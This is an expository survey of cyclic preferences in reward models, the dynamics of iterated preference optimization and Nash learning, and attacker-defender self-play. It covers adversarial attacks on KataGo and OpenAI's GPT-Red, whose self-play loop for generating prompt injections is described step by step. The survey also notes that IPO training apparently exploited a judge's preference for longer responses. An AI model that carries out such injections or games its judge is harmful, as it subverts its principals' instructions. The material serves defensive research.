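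To test the General Preference Model, Zhang and colleagues constructed cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction following. They switched criteria between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness and C beat A on honesty. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of these preferences correctly, and Bradley-Terry predicted 50% to 63%. No single ranking can match more than two of the three preferences in such a cycle, so Bradley-Terry was often close to its limit. The result shows that the General Preference Model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show that ordinary preferences contain any, because the researchers constructed these cycles themselves.

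In the original paper, the General Preference Model also outscored Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, which tests whether a preference model picks the better of two responses. With Gemma-2B as the base, its best version scored 82.3% and Bradley-Terry scored 74.9%. But when Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained both in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Bradley-Terry scored 79.8% and the General Preference Model scored at most 81.0%. At the two sizes that both papers tested, the General Preference Model's scores differed by less than a point between the papers, so most of the original advantage came from a weaker Bradley-Terry baseline.

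The General Preference Model's advantage also depended on the measure when Zhang and colleagues used the models to train a language model. After three rounds, training with it led to higher win rates on AlpacaEval than Bradley-Terry training in all four settings, but to lower win rates in all four after correcting for response length. In one setting, the responses were 65% longer than those from Bradley-Terry training.

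Huang and colleagues proposed the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which follows the split into transitive and cyclic components by adding an ordinary reward to the positions on planes. They argue that positions alone have difficulty representing a response that beats every member of a cycle. A single plane cannot represent one, because the members of the cycle must surround the centre, while a response can only beat those within half a turn of it in one direction. A separate reward can raise that response's score enough to beat them all.

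Their main test was *RewardBench 2* (2025), in which a preference model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best General Preference Model | Best Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The gain over the best alternative was 1.23 points with Gemma-2B and 0.85 with Llama-3.1-8B.

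Huang and colleagues then used the preference models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. They adapted an existing method, self-play preference optimization, which approximates a multiplicative-weights step against the current model's own responses. Their version, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization, multiplies the transitive part of the payoffs by 1 + 1/√t in round t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. Over the three rounds, the weight of the cyclic part therefore rises from 0 to 0.29 and then 0.42, while that of the transitive part falls from 2 to 1.71 and then 1.58.

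The table shows win rates, in per cent, after the third round. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length, and Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult prompts.

| Preference model and method | AlpacaEval (Gemma-2B judge) | Arena-Hard (Gemma-2B judge) | AlpacaEval (Llama-3.1-8B judge) | Arena-Hard (Llama-3.1-8B judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, fixed weights | 40.08 | 40.9 | 40.56 | 43.7 |
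| General Preference Model, fixed weights | 40.25 | 42.1 | 41.14 | 41.2 |
| Hybrid, fixed weights | 43.00 | 43.6 | 40.62 | 44.6 |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 44.75 | 46.8 | 41.90 | 44.7 |

Each column names a judge, the base model for the preference model that guided training. Changing weights scored higher than fixed weights in every column, but by only 0.1 points in the last. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, changing weights scored higher with the Gemma-2B judge (8.24 against 8.11 out of 10) but lower with the Llama-3.1-8B judge (7.86 against 8.21).

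### Cycles, ties, noise or extra capacity

RewardBench 2 contains no cycles, so a higher score on it cannot come from predicting them. It tests whether a preference model ranks correct responses above incorrect ones, which a model that gives each response a single reward could do perfectly. Most of the hybrid's 1.23-point gain came from questions about factual accuracy and staying on topic, while it did worse than the best alternative in mathematics and precise instruction following. Cycles could still affect the score indirectly. If the training data contain contradictory comparisons, the cyclic part of the model may fit them and leave a more accurate reward. Fitting labelling errors could have the same effect, though, so a higher score would not show which of the two the cyclic part had fitted.

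Huang and colleagues point to the benchmark's Ties section, which tests whether a preference model avoids strong preferences between equally correct answers. With Gemma-2B, the hybrid scored 39.22% on this section, against 37.25% for Bradley-Terry and 38.24% for the better General Preference Model. All the reported scores fit multiples of 1/102, so the hybrid appears to lead by only one or two prompts. Handling ties also doesn't require a cyclic part, since a reward model can give equal answers equal rewards.

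Noise could account for much of the overall gain too. Removing a single component of the hybrid, such as the limit on reward size, changed the average score by up to 1.14 points, and three of the twelve reduced versions did better than the full one.

Extra capacity is the explanation with the most direct support. A part of the model is purely cyclic only if the positions of the responses average to the centre. In the Gemma-2B version that Huang and colleagues checked, the average position was about halfway from the centre to the edge. Some responses therefore beat most others even in the "cyclic" part, so that part is partly a second reward.

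The training results suggest the same. In the first round with changing weights, the cyclic part had zero weight, yet the hybrid already reached 40.3% on AlpacaEval with the Gemma-2B judge, compared with 37.4% for Bradley-Terry and 35.9% for the General Preference Model. In another experiment, the researchers reversed the schedule so strongly that the transitive part had a negative weight in all three rounds. Training should then have favoured responses with lower rewards, but the win rate still rose from 33.1% to 37.3%, so the cyclic part must have carried a good deal of information about ordinary quality.

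A more direct test would take trios of real responses that the hybrid predicts to be cyclic and ask many people to compare all three pairs. If the cycles are real, new raters should reproduce them. Ties would give results near 50%, and cycles learned from labelling errors would mostly disappear. Having each rater repeat all three comparisons would also show whether individuals are inconsistent or whether consistent people disagree with each other.

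## Oscillation and collapse in iterated preference optimization

In preference optimization, whether successive models follow a cycle in the preferences depends on which model generates the responses, how large the updates are, and which model serves as the reference policy.

### One round, step by step

*S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop much like iterative DPO. The current model writes five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, and PairRM, a small preference model, estimates how often each response would win. The researchers then train the model on the best and worst responses. Each response's estimated win rate determines how far its probability should rise or fall from its value under the current model, which serves as the reference policy. The updated model then writes the responses for the next round and serves as the new reference policy.

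Other developers refresh less of the training setup between iterations. They may keep adding responses from an earlier model or a fixed dataset, or hold the reference policy constant.

### The update as a formula

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is a relative of DPO for which the best new policy in each round has an exact formula. Take one prompt and a fixed list of responses. Let Pᵢⱼ be the chance that the judge prefers response i to response j, μ the sampler's probabilities and r the reference policy. IPO looks for the policy π that maximises

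(average win rate of π against responses from μ) − (1/β) KL(π‖r)

Here β is the strength of the update, whereas in the section on learning dynamics it is the strength of an anchor. A larger β here means a weaker penalty.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. This means that (Pμ)ᵢ − (1/β) ln(πᵢ/rᵢ) has the same value for every response, where (Pμ)ᵢ is response i's average win rate against the sampler. Solving for πᵢ gives

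πᵢ ∝ rᵢ e^(β(Pμ)ᵢ)

For each comparison, the IPO loss pushes the gap between the winner's and the loser's ln(πᵢ/rᵢ) towards β/2, so developers don't have to calculate the average win rates. If there are only two responses and one wins two thirds of the time, the opposing pushes balance at a gap of β/6.

For example, in a Condorcet cycle, brief responses beat thorough ones, thorough ones beat cautious ones, and cautious ones beat brief ones, each two thirds of the time. Suppose the current model writes all the samples and β is 5.

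| | Brief | Thorough | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Average win rate against it | 51.7% | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| New policy, with the current model as reference | 53.6% | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| New policy, with the equal mixture as reference | 35.7% | 25.6% | 38.8% |

When the current model is the reference, the new policy keeps the old imbalance and adds to it. Using the equal mixture as the reference each time stops the imbalance from carrying over, so the policy stays closer to equal thirds.

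If the current policy x is both sampler and reference, the formula becomes xᵢ′ ∝ xᵢ e^(β(Px)ᵢ). Subtracting 50% from every win rate multiplies every term by the same factor, which normalization cancels. The update is therefore multiplicative weights with step size β, and in a cycle like this one it always moves the policy away from the equal mixture.

The sampler also affects which response IPO favours. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that X beats both Y and Z 55% of the time and Y beats Z 95% of the time. If the sampler produces all three equally often, Y's average win rate is 63% and X's is 53%, so IPO favours Y although X beats it. If 90% of the samples are Y and the rest are split evenly, X's average is 55% and Y's is 52%, so IPO favours X. Chen, He and colleagues prove that when one response beats all others, some sampling distribution ranks it first, but no single distribution does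 so for all preferences. Sampling from the current model can help, because once training has moved towards Y, most samples are Y and the probability of X starts to rise. Successive models can therefore change favourites even when the preferences contain no cycle.

### When the policy oscillates

Chen, He and colleagues combine the developer's choices in one update rule with three settings:

- α is how closely the reference policy follows the current model. At 0 the reference is a fixed policy r, at 1 it is the current policy x, and in between it is proportional to x^α r^(1−α).
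- λ is the share of samples that the current model writes. The rest come from a fixed source.
- β is the update strength.

They then analyse three responses in a cycle, each of which beats the next with probability ½ + a. The equal mixture of the three is both the fixed reference and the fixed source of samples, so training leaves a policy that starts at this mixture unchanged. The theorem describes what happens to a policy that starts slightly away from it.

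Each round carries over a fraction α of the departure through the reference policy. The comparisons add a push at right angles to it, because a surplus of one response helps the response that beats it and hurts the one it beats. The push is βλa/√3 times as large as the departure. By Pythagoras's theorem, each round therefore multiplies the departure by

√(α² + β²λ²a²/3)

If this factor is greater than 1, the policy spirals away from the equal mixture and keeps oscillating. When α is 1, the factor exceeds 1 for every β, as long as some samples come from the current model.

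A second theorem covers any set of preferences. Let A be the matrix of win rates minus 50%, and ‖A‖ the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Training converges to a single policy from any starting point if

α + ½βλ‖A‖ < 1

The table applies both theorems to Condorcet's example, where a is 1/6 and ‖A‖ is √3/6. The last column gives the length of one full turn when βλ is at the threshold for oscillation.

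| α | Certain to converge if βλ is below | Oscillates if βλ is above | Rounds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 14 |

Between the two thresholds, small departures die out, but the theorems don't cover large ones. The gap exists partly because ‖A‖ doesn't distinguish cycles from rankings. Three responses with equal margins have the same ‖A‖ whether they form a cycle or a ranking, so the condition for convergence can be much stricter than it needs to be.

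### When the policy collapses

The same settings lead to a different outcome if the responses have a clear order. Chen, He and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if, whenever response A ranks above B and B ranks above C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Every Bradley-Terry model meets this condition.

Suppose the best response wins 5 percentage points more often against the sampler than the second best does. With β at 5, one round adds 0.25 to the logarithm of their probability ratio. The next round keeps a fraction α of that and adds another 0.25, so the total approaches 0.25/(1 − α). If the policy starts with equal probabilities and this starting policy is also the fixed reference, the best response ends up 1.3 times as likely as the second best when α is 0, 12 times as likely when α is 0.9, and 148 times as likely when α is 0.95.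 If α is 1, the ratio grows without limit. In that case, Chen, He and colleagues prove that the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability, falls to zero.

For α below 1, they show that the policy never collapses completely but comes arbitrarily close as βλ/(1 − α) grows. The update rule does not support reading the λ in this ratio as evidence that sampling from the current model is a cause of collapse, because the best response also gains in every round when all the samples come from a fixed source. In their simulations, a larger λ left the final policy slightly less concentrated.

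A win rate rewards a model for always giving the best response, so collapse does harm only if developers want varied responses or the judge's ranking is wrong.

### The same results for DPO

DPO has no such exact formula. In effect, it fits Bradley-Terry ratings to the sampled comparisons and uses them in place of the average win rates. When preferences are cyclic, these ratings depend on which pairs the sampler draws, so the policy can follow the cycle.

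When win rates are near 50%, log-odds change four times as fast as win rates, so the sideways push in DPO is four times as large as in IPO. In Condorcet's example with α at 0.9, DPO oscillates once βλ exceeds about 1.1, compared with 4.5 for IPO. When preferences are strongly transitive, DPO collapses much as IPO does. Like IPO, DPO is guaranteed to converge for a range of settings, but its condition is far stricter because it depends on the square of the sampler's smallest probability.

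### Simulations with human ratings

To test the theory, Chen, He and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in scores on that quality into a win rate. They kept the 4,924 sets of preferences that were strongly transitive and the 118 that contained a cycle, and discarded the rest.

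The update rule ran for 3,000 rounds on each set, starting from equal probabilities. For the cyclic sets, oscillations grew stronger on average as α or βλ increased, though with large differences between sets. One example settled when α and βλ were low but kept oscillating with α at 0.45 and βλ at 8. For the strongly transitive sets, raising either value drove the final entropy close to zero. With DPO, α made little difference to the strength of the oscillations, which depended mainly on β and λ.

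The patterns persisted when the researchers replaced the exact win rates with estimates from five simulated comparisons per pair. However, the timing of the oscillations then varied so much between runs that averaging the runs hid the oscillations.

The cycles in the 118 sets come from switching between qualities, so they do not show how often people's preferences are cyclic. The scores are real, but the policy was a list of four probabilities rather than a trained language model.

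### Four responses and a language model

The update rule, like the guarantees for learning in games, assumes a fixed list of responses whose probabilities can be adjusted separately. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum in every round, whereas a language model learns from a few samples per prompt and stops well short of it.

The convergence guarantees weaken as the number of responses grows. For K responses, ‖A‖ can be as large as (K − 1)/2. With 1,000 responses and a fixed reference, IPO is then guaranteed to converge only if βλ is below 0.004. If half the samples come from the current model and half are drawn uniformly from the responses, DPO's condition requires βλ to be below 1/16,000,000. Training may well converge far outside these limits, so the theorems are of little help in choosing safe settings for a real model.

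The comparison is more convincing if each "response" stands for a style. Training can plausibly make a model's answers briefer or more cautious across many prompts at once, so a cycle among a few styles could affect the whole model. But training can also produce answers that beat all of those styles, a possibility the update rule leaves out. Cycling is therefore most likely once such improvements have become rare.

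### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed a goal that makes sense even when preferences are cyclic. Nash learning from human feedback treats the judge's preferences as a game between two policies and looks for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of (win rate of π against π′)]

This policy is a Nash equilibrium and wins at least 50% of comparisons against any other. In Condorcet's example, it gives each response a third of the time. But Nash learning assumes the judge's preferences are correct, so if a cycle comes from the judge's errors, the equilibrium mixes responses for no good reason.

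Most versions keep a penalty of strength τ for moving away from a reference policy. The equilibrium then satisfies

πᵢ ∝ rᵢ e^((Pπ)ᵢ/τ)

This is the IPO formula with the policy as its own sampler and β equal to 1/τ. The equilibrium is therefore a policy that another round of IPO with the same reference would leave unchanged. Repeated rounds do not always reach it, but the update rule of Chen, He and colleagues offers a way to approach it safely. When all samples come from the current model, any policy that the rule leaves unchanged is an equilibrium with τ equal to (1 − α)/β. Developers can therefore raise α and lower β without changing the equilibrium, as long as they keep this ratio fixed.

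A reference policy that follows the model closely is destabilizing only if the updates stay large. In Condorcet's example with τ at 0.05, a fixed reference (α = 0) requires β to be 20, and every round nearly doubles a small departure from the equal mixture. With α at 0.9 and β at 2, every round shrinks the departure by about 8%.

### What the algorithms guarantee

Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) uses the current model as both sampler and reference. It trains the model so that the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one matches β times the amount by which its average win rate exceeds 50%. This approximates multiplicative weights, so SPPO corresponds to the case where α and λ are both 1 and any cycle is unstable. Its guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all T rounds, whose exploitability shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Developers normally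 deploy the last iterate, which the guarantee does not cover.

Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD and extragradient preference optimization both have convergence guarantees for the last iterate. Zhou and colleagues prove that with exact win rates, the extragradient method's distance from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step. The method needs a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the unpenalised equilibrium. In their experiments, which included language models, it outperformed the other methods tested when all were trained for the same number of epochs.

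In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) point out that the neural-network version of the extragradient method requires samples drawn uniformly from all possible responses, which is impractical when the responses are sentences. They study neural-network policies trained by adjusting their weights. For Online IPO, which compares fresh samples from the current model at every step, they prove that the last iterate converges if the penalty is strong enough. They do not know whether this condition is necessary or only an artefact of the proof.

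Their own method, Nash Prox, adds a second penalty for moving away from a slowly updated copy of the model. This penalty disappears once the model stops changing, so it steadies training without changing the equilibrium it converges to. For a closely related algorithm, they prove that the last iterate converges to the penalised equilibrium even when the original penalty is weak. The proof assumes that the network responds smoothly to changes in its weights and that training can't get stuck at a poor solution. They verify these conditions for simple policies, but not for a large language model.

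Nash Prox did best in a comparison on an artificial game with neural-network policies, averaged over 25 runs. Exploitability did not fall steadily for any of the other methods, including the extragradient method, and Online DPO diverged.

In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues avoid a regularization penalty by using optimistic multiplicative weights. After an initial period of oscillation, the last iterate approaches an equilibrium of the original game, and its distance from that equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step. The proof assumes an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability, which means every response must win exactly 50% of the time against that equilibrium. A language model can produce gibberish, which wins less than half the time against any sensible mixture of answers, so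 the assumption fails unless someone first restricts the set of responses.

| Method | Policy that converges | Target | Main condition | Tested on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | average of all rounds | equilibrium without a penalty | the network can fit every update | yes |
| Extragradient | last iterate | equilibrium with a penalty | separately adjustable probabilities | yes |
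| Nash Prox | last iterate, for a related algorithm | equilibrium with a penalty | a well-behaved network | yes |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | last iterate | equilibrium without a penalty | an equilibrium that uses every response | no |

Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested their method only on games they constructed with 10 or 100 responses, because they lacked the resources to train a language model. SPPO did not converge in any of these games. The researchers suggest that ten training steps per round may have been too few for SPPO to fit each update. More steps might not help, though, because even an exact multiplicative-weights update moves away from the equilibrium of a cyclic game.

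Tiapkin and colleagues trained a language model, Gemma-3-4B, and had a larger model judge the results. They left out Nash-MD and the extragradient method, which they estimated would take around 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons that the method in that row won.

| | Online DPO | Online IPO | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Prox | 53.4 | 56.3 | 94.3 |
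| Online DPO | | 52.8 | 93.3 |
| Online IPO | | | 93.6 |

Nash Prox won every comparison, but this isn't evidence that it won because it handles cycles. Online DPO, which does not aim for an equilibrium and diverged in the artificial game, beat Online IPO, which does aim for one. A single rating per model also fits the three trained models almost perfectly. The log-odds of Nash Prox beating Online DPO and of Online DPO beating Online IPO add up to 0.251, close to the 0.252 for Nash Prox beating Online IPO. Steadier training could explain Nash Prox's advantage just as well.

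### The instability in SPPO

Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained with SPPO can get worse from round to round for a reason unrelated to cycles. PairRM often predicts a decisive win for one of two responses that mean nearly the same thing. SPPO treats the predicted win rate as an exact target, so it trains the model to separate responses that hardly differ.

Their remedy, S-SPPO, scores the similarity of two responses from 0 to 1 and moves the predicted win rate closer to 50% the more similar they are. If the similarity is 0.9, a predicted win rate of 90% becomes 54%. They also add a term to the loss that keeps the model's internal representations of the two responses apart. The table shows scores for Llama-3-8B after each round, with AlpacaEval figures corrected for length.

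| Benchmark | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (%) | SPPO | 31.73 | 35.15 | 38.77 |
| | S-SPPO | 31.33 | 37.07 | 40.95 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | SPPO | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| | S-SPPO | 8.03 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | SPPO | 31.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| | S-SPPO | 30.0 | 30.6 | 31.5 |

The researchers describe SPPO's decline on Arena-Hard as a severe collapse, but its score fell by 1.2 points there and by 0.08 points on MT-Bench. With Mistral-7B, SPPO's scores rose in every round on all three benchmarks. The evidence that overconfident judgements caused the decline is also indirect. When the researchers tested the two parts of S-SPPO separately, they reported only scores on AlpacaEval, where SPPO had not declined.

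Shrinking the win rates could still help if preferences are cyclic, because it reduces the margin a and therefore the sideways push that drives the oscillation. The cycle itself remains, since shrinking never reverses a preference.

In the same study, Mistral-7B's length-corrected AlpacaEval score went from 23.8% to 24.2% and then 22.3% over three rounds of iterative DPO. With iterative IPO, the score fell from 23.8% to 21.1% and then 20.1%, while responses became 63% longer. The added length suggests that IPO was exploiting the judge's preference for longer responses, which can happen even with a perfectly transitive judge.

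### Looking for a cycle in full-scale training

None of these language-model experiments shows a sustained cycle, but three rounds are too few to reveal one. In Condorcet's example with α at 0.9, a policy at the threshold for oscillation needs about 14 rounds to complete one cycle, so three rounds would cover about a fifth of it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also used new prompts in every round, so a cycle could develop only if what the model learned from one prompt carried over to others.

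The usual scores would not show a cycle either, because benchmarks such as AlpacaEval compare each generation with the same outside model. A rise followed by a fall in these scores could come from a cycle, overfitting to the judge, or chance. Online methods are better candidates for cycling because they refresh the sampler at every training step and so go through hundreds of small rounds. However, Tiapkin and colleagues published win rates only between finished models, not between checkpoints of the same run.

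A direct test would run at least 30 rounds on the same prompts, save every checkpoint and have a new judge compare all the checkpoints with one another. It would need to compare them separately for each prompt or type of prompt, because an average over prompts at different points in their cycles could look steady, as the average across the noisy simulations of Chen, He and colleagues did. In a real cycle, later checkpoints would lose to some earlier ones, and the model would return to earlier styles of answer.

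## Attackers and defenders trained against each other

Researchers have tested old checkpoints against new ones for several pairs of attackers and defenders. The most detailed results come from Go, where every game has a clear winner and any two checkpoints can play as many games as needed.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by self-play. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would almost always lose to KataGo and learn little, so the researchers started with early, weak KataGo checkpoints and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

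The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning that KataGo did not examine possible continuations before each move. The researchers blocked the adversary's strategy with a hard-coded rule and repeated the training. The second adversary found an unrelated weakness and won all 1,048 test games against the patched program playing without search. It also won 72% of games against the unpatched program searching 10 million positions (called "visits") per move, far more than KataGo needs for superhuman play.

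Go researchers call this second weakness the "cyclic attack" because it involves a ring of stones. The name doesn't refer to strategy cycles, so "ring attack" is less confusing.

The same adversary beats KataGo but loses to most amateurs. Since KataGo beats those amateurs, the three form a non-transitive cycle. If the favourite in each pairing wins nearly every game, the Nash equilibrium for choosing among the three picks each about a third of the time, which gives an amateur the same weight as KataGo, a superhuman program.

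Wang and colleagues contrast this with the spinning-top hypothesis, under which games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger. But their cycle links a superhuman program to one that loses to amateurs, not strong players to each other, so it contradicts the expectation that much stronger players reliably beat much weaker ones. Czarnecki and colleagues were unlikely to find such a cycle in their board games, because they created their players by varying the settings of search programs and did not train any of them to exploit another.

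KataGo's own training never followed this cycle in the payoffs. In self-play, both sides have the same blind spot, so neither exploits it and the games provide little training signal to correct it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether repeated training could remove the weakness. Their first defender, D0, was a 2022 version of KataGo, and their first attacker, A0, was the adversary with the ring attack. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the defender further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. Once its win rate levelled off, they trained the attacker against the new defender until the attacker won most games or reached a limit on computing power. D1 learned to stop A0, A1 learned to beat D1, and so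 on up to D9 and A9.

They then played all the defenders against all the attackers. With at least 16 visits per move, each defender usually beat every earlier attacker. The attackers also usually beat every earlier defender. This is the steady escalation described in the first section. In a cycle, some old defenders would have stopped later attackers again.

The two sides kept their abilities for different reasons. The defenders' training data covered all the previous rounds, so each new defender kept practising against old attackers. The attackers trained for so many more steps that all the data from one round had dropped out by the end of the next, so they did not keep practising against old defenders. They may not have needed to, because if each defender keeps all the defences of the earlier ones, any attack that gets past the latest defender will also get past the earlier ones. Keeping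 old training data for one side can therefore produce escalation on both sides.

A weak attacker can also make a defender look strong. A5, A6 and A8 did relatively poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, so someone who stopped after round eight might have concluded that D8 was close to robust. But A9, which trained for longer, beat every defender, even when the defenders searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the three earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

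### Past attackers and new ones

D9 beat all the attackers from A0 to A8, but A9 won 42% of its games against D9 at 65,536 visits per move. The researchers also trained a new attacker that had never played D1 to D8, starting from an early checkpoint of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack. This attacker won 81% of its games against D9 at 512 visits per move. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train D9.

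They tested two other defences. KataGo's developer had trained it partly on self-play games that started from positions based on the ring attack. These made up 0.08% of self-play games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The researchers also built a new Go program on a vision transformer to find out whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board.

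| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (D0) | original adversary (A0) | 4,096 | 97% |
| D9 | A9 | 65,536 | 42% |
| D9 | new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| D9 | new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | attacker with a different exploit | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | another retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
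| Vision transformer | retrained A0 | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained on positions from both attackers that beat the December 2023 version, but it still lost more than half its games to the next attacker.

The cross-generation table couldn't have revealed D9's weakness to the new attacker, because it includes only the attackers produced in the nine rounds. In the terms Simione and Nolfi used for predators and prey, D9 had made historical progress but much less global progress.

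The new attacker had found another version of the ring attack. The attackers from the nine rounds had also used versions that differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones around it. These differences hardly matter to human players, who can easily learn to stop the attack in general. D9 seems to have learned to handle particular versions without learning what they had in common.

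The nine rounds still made KataGo harder to beat. At 4,096 visits, the new attacker won only 4% of games against D9, while the original adversary had won 97% against D0. A second new attacker also failed when D9 searched deeply. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. But A9's total was only 26% of D9's, because D9's includes KataGo's original training. Tseng and colleagues suggest that if finding attacks took less computing power, defenders could train on many more of them, and these might eventually cover the whole family of attacks.

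The transformer's defeat rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines a transformer with a convolutional network and tests the result against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a combined network that resisted ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable to them.

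### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied the same idea to language models on a much larger scale. GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026, is a language model that specialises in prompt injection, the use of untrusted text to make another model act against its instructions. The text may come from a user or from something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a self-play loop with these steps:

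1. The training system chooses a task, a defender, a goal for the attack and a place where the attacker may insert text.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees the result and revises it.
3. The attacker submits a final version and gets no reward if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
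5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

Reinforcement learning then updates both models. The defender's reward usually depends on the original task as well as the attack, so one side's gain doesn't have to equal the other's loss. Robinson's guarantee for zero-sum games therefore doesn't apply here.

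GPT-Red trained against many defenders, including past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI started it from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power to train it as for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

To study how such a contest develops, the researchers ran controlled experiments with a simpler kind of task, in which the attacker tries to make the defender disobey instructions from a higher-priority source. The attacker's success rate against the defender it was training with rose when the attacker discovered a new approach and fell when the defender learned to stop it. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more complex ones only later.

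Either escalation or cycling could cause these rises and dips, and the only way to distinguish them is to compare checkpoints from different times. Wallace and colleagues did this and found later attackers "nearly monotonically better" at breaking all the defender checkpoints, early and late. This is evidence of escalation, at least for attackers on the one task where the researchers show the comparison.

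During self-play, the defenders' average resistance to attacks from outside the training contest rose fairly steadily. It rose faster, and ended higher, than when the defenders trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could try out its attacks and revise them. Like the nine rounds in Go, this contest improved resistance to some attacks that the defenders had not trained on.

### One defender or many

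The researchers also trained attackers against a defender that was not updated. These attackers did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to keep using the same few strategies. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that attacks converged on a few themes when only the attacker was learning, but stayed varied in self-play. If the defender never changes, an attack that works keeps working, so training doesn't push the attacker to find others.

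In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks even though the defender was updated. When it faced several defenders that resisted different attacks, it did better by first finding each one's vulnerabilities.

In one test, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders. The researchers then took the attacks it had found against each defender and tried them on the other eight. Some did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to their targets. The researchers report no comparable test of attackers trained against one defender, so this test doesn't show that training against many defenders caused the variety in attacks.

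The test does suggest that the payoffs could produce a cycle, because the cycle in the first section's example arose from attacks that work on one defender but not on another. An attacker that faces such defenders together has to keep all its attacks. But the nine defenders were separate models, so the test can't show whether successive versions of one defender would alternate in which attacks they resist.

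### How robust GPT-5.6 is

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red for several previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). When the researchers replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other models, including ones up to GPT-5.2, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. Successive releases also became steadily more resistant to GPT-Red itself. Both results fit escalation, although the later models may also have improved for other reasons.

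OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, the kind that arrive in a user's message. In a harder test with indirect injections, GPT-Red could test its attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but it still succeeded in less than 4% of attempts. With one grading error corrected, GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for a public competition in 2025. It resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks when tested on scenarios and strong attacks that OpenAI had held out of training.

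OpenAI trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5 and then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the defender trained last. The low failure rates therefore belong just below the diagonal of a cross-generation table, where a defender faces the attacker it trained against. In Go, each new defender also quickly came to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on at 256 visits. The weakness appeared only when the researchers trained another attacker. GPT-Red can revise its attacks during a test, which makes it a harder challenge than a fixed list of attacks, but this does not replace further training against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues report no attacker trained specifically against the finished model.

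*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, makes the same point about programs that detect malicious text. Its automated attacker can repeat its search against any improved detector. The most robust defences in its tests instead restricted where an AI agent may get the inputs for its actions.

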